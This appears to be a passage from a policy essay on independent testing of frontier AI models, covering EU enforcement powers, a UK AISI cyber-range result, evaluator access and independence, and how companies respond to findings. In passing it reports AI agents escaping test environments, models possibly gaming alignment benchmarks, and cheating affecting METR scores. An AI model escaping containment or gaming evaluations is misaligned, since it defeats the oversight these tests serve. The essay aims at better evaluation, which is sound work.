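The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it may demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent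 experts to test it. A company cannot end the testing because it dislikes a result. The Act still obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the public may see no more of the Commission's evidence than it saw of METR's.

On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission would have the least power over this testing, which is already the hardest part of the companies' work for outsiders to see.

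### A neutral test that may have come out too high

A neutral tester's mistakes can also raise a score. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated computer network for models to attack, imitated a well-protected company and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

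UK AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more starting access than it intended. The test therefore measured only the chance of taking over the network once the models had that access, which was close to 100%. Readers can correct for this by multiplying that figure by the chance that the models gain the extra access by themselves. If they could do so half the time, they would succeed by this route about half the time. They might also find another route, so the true figure for the intended test lies between that product and the published result. Without the disclosure, readers would have taken the published result as the true figure.

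The institute also disclosed that the safeguards were off and that nobody was defending the network. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do under favourable conditions, and weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user could break into a guarded company. The phrase "every completed run" also excludes runs that broke off, which might have failed. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to interpret if that model had the same head start. Rerunning the test with the error fixed would settle most of these questions, and the next tester can learn what to change from an honest description of the error.

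### Access without evidence

Access alone does not make a test valid. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and examines how to make the results of the promised access useful. A tester can work in the developer's office, read every log and still choose tasks that are too easy or miss the model's cheating. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

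Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards instead of having to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement.

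Tests of capability are less open to dispute, since a program either runs or it doesn't. But METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 23, only because of how it scored cheating. Because METR explained all three, someone who disagrees with its usual rule can use another figure. If an embedded tester had published only a verdict, with the evidence redacted, readers could not have recalculated the result.

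### Whether anyone acts on the results

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

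For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a changed model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. The 86% is better read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company that quietly fixed a problem or credited its own staff would count as unresponsive. Some findings may also not have justified a change. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

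The study covers the years before embedded testing, and many third-party findings concern matters other than disputed capabilities. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that a neutral result will settle a dispute in practice. A developer can accept a finding and change nothing, and outsiders would often be unable to tell this from an unannounced fix. The study recommends formal procedures for response and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and energy. The parties to a capability dispute could achieve part of this by agreeing beforehand what each result would oblige them to do.

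### Independence and access pull apart

The case for putting independence first is that an embedded tester depends on the company in ways that a rule against payment doesn't prevent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

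Formal rules cover only some of these ties. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical, an evaluator receives a lucrative offer from the company during the evaluation and worries that a bad report would also end his invitations. Disclosure would not remove the worry about invitations, because the company chooses which evaluators to invite back.

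The best argument for access is that a tester with only the public product, however independent, may be confidently wrong, because it cannot tell a refusal from an inability or learn what a company's unreleased model can do. Testers that depend on a company for access also haven't always deferred to it. METR published its doubt about Anthropic's warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed.

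Whether a tester's independence or access matters more depends on the claim. Independence should come first when a developer says that a released model can do something, because the tester needs only the public model and fresh tasks, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. If the developer says that its model cannot do something dangerous, access should come first, because nearly any limit on access biases the test toward that answer. A tester who has a few social ties to the developer, but also has a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune, is better placed to refute the claim than one who has no ties and can only chat with the model. If the tester with ties also finds nothing, those ties matter again, because outsiders cannot see how hard the tester looked.

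*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments, which can in principle run a tester's secret questions on a developer's secret model without revealing either to the other side. This would help testers who don't want to send private tasks to a developer's servers, but they would still need the skill and time to elicit the model's capabilities well. Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would stop a company from choosing its evaluator by choosing whom to pay, but someone other than the company would still have to decide which evaluators get access.
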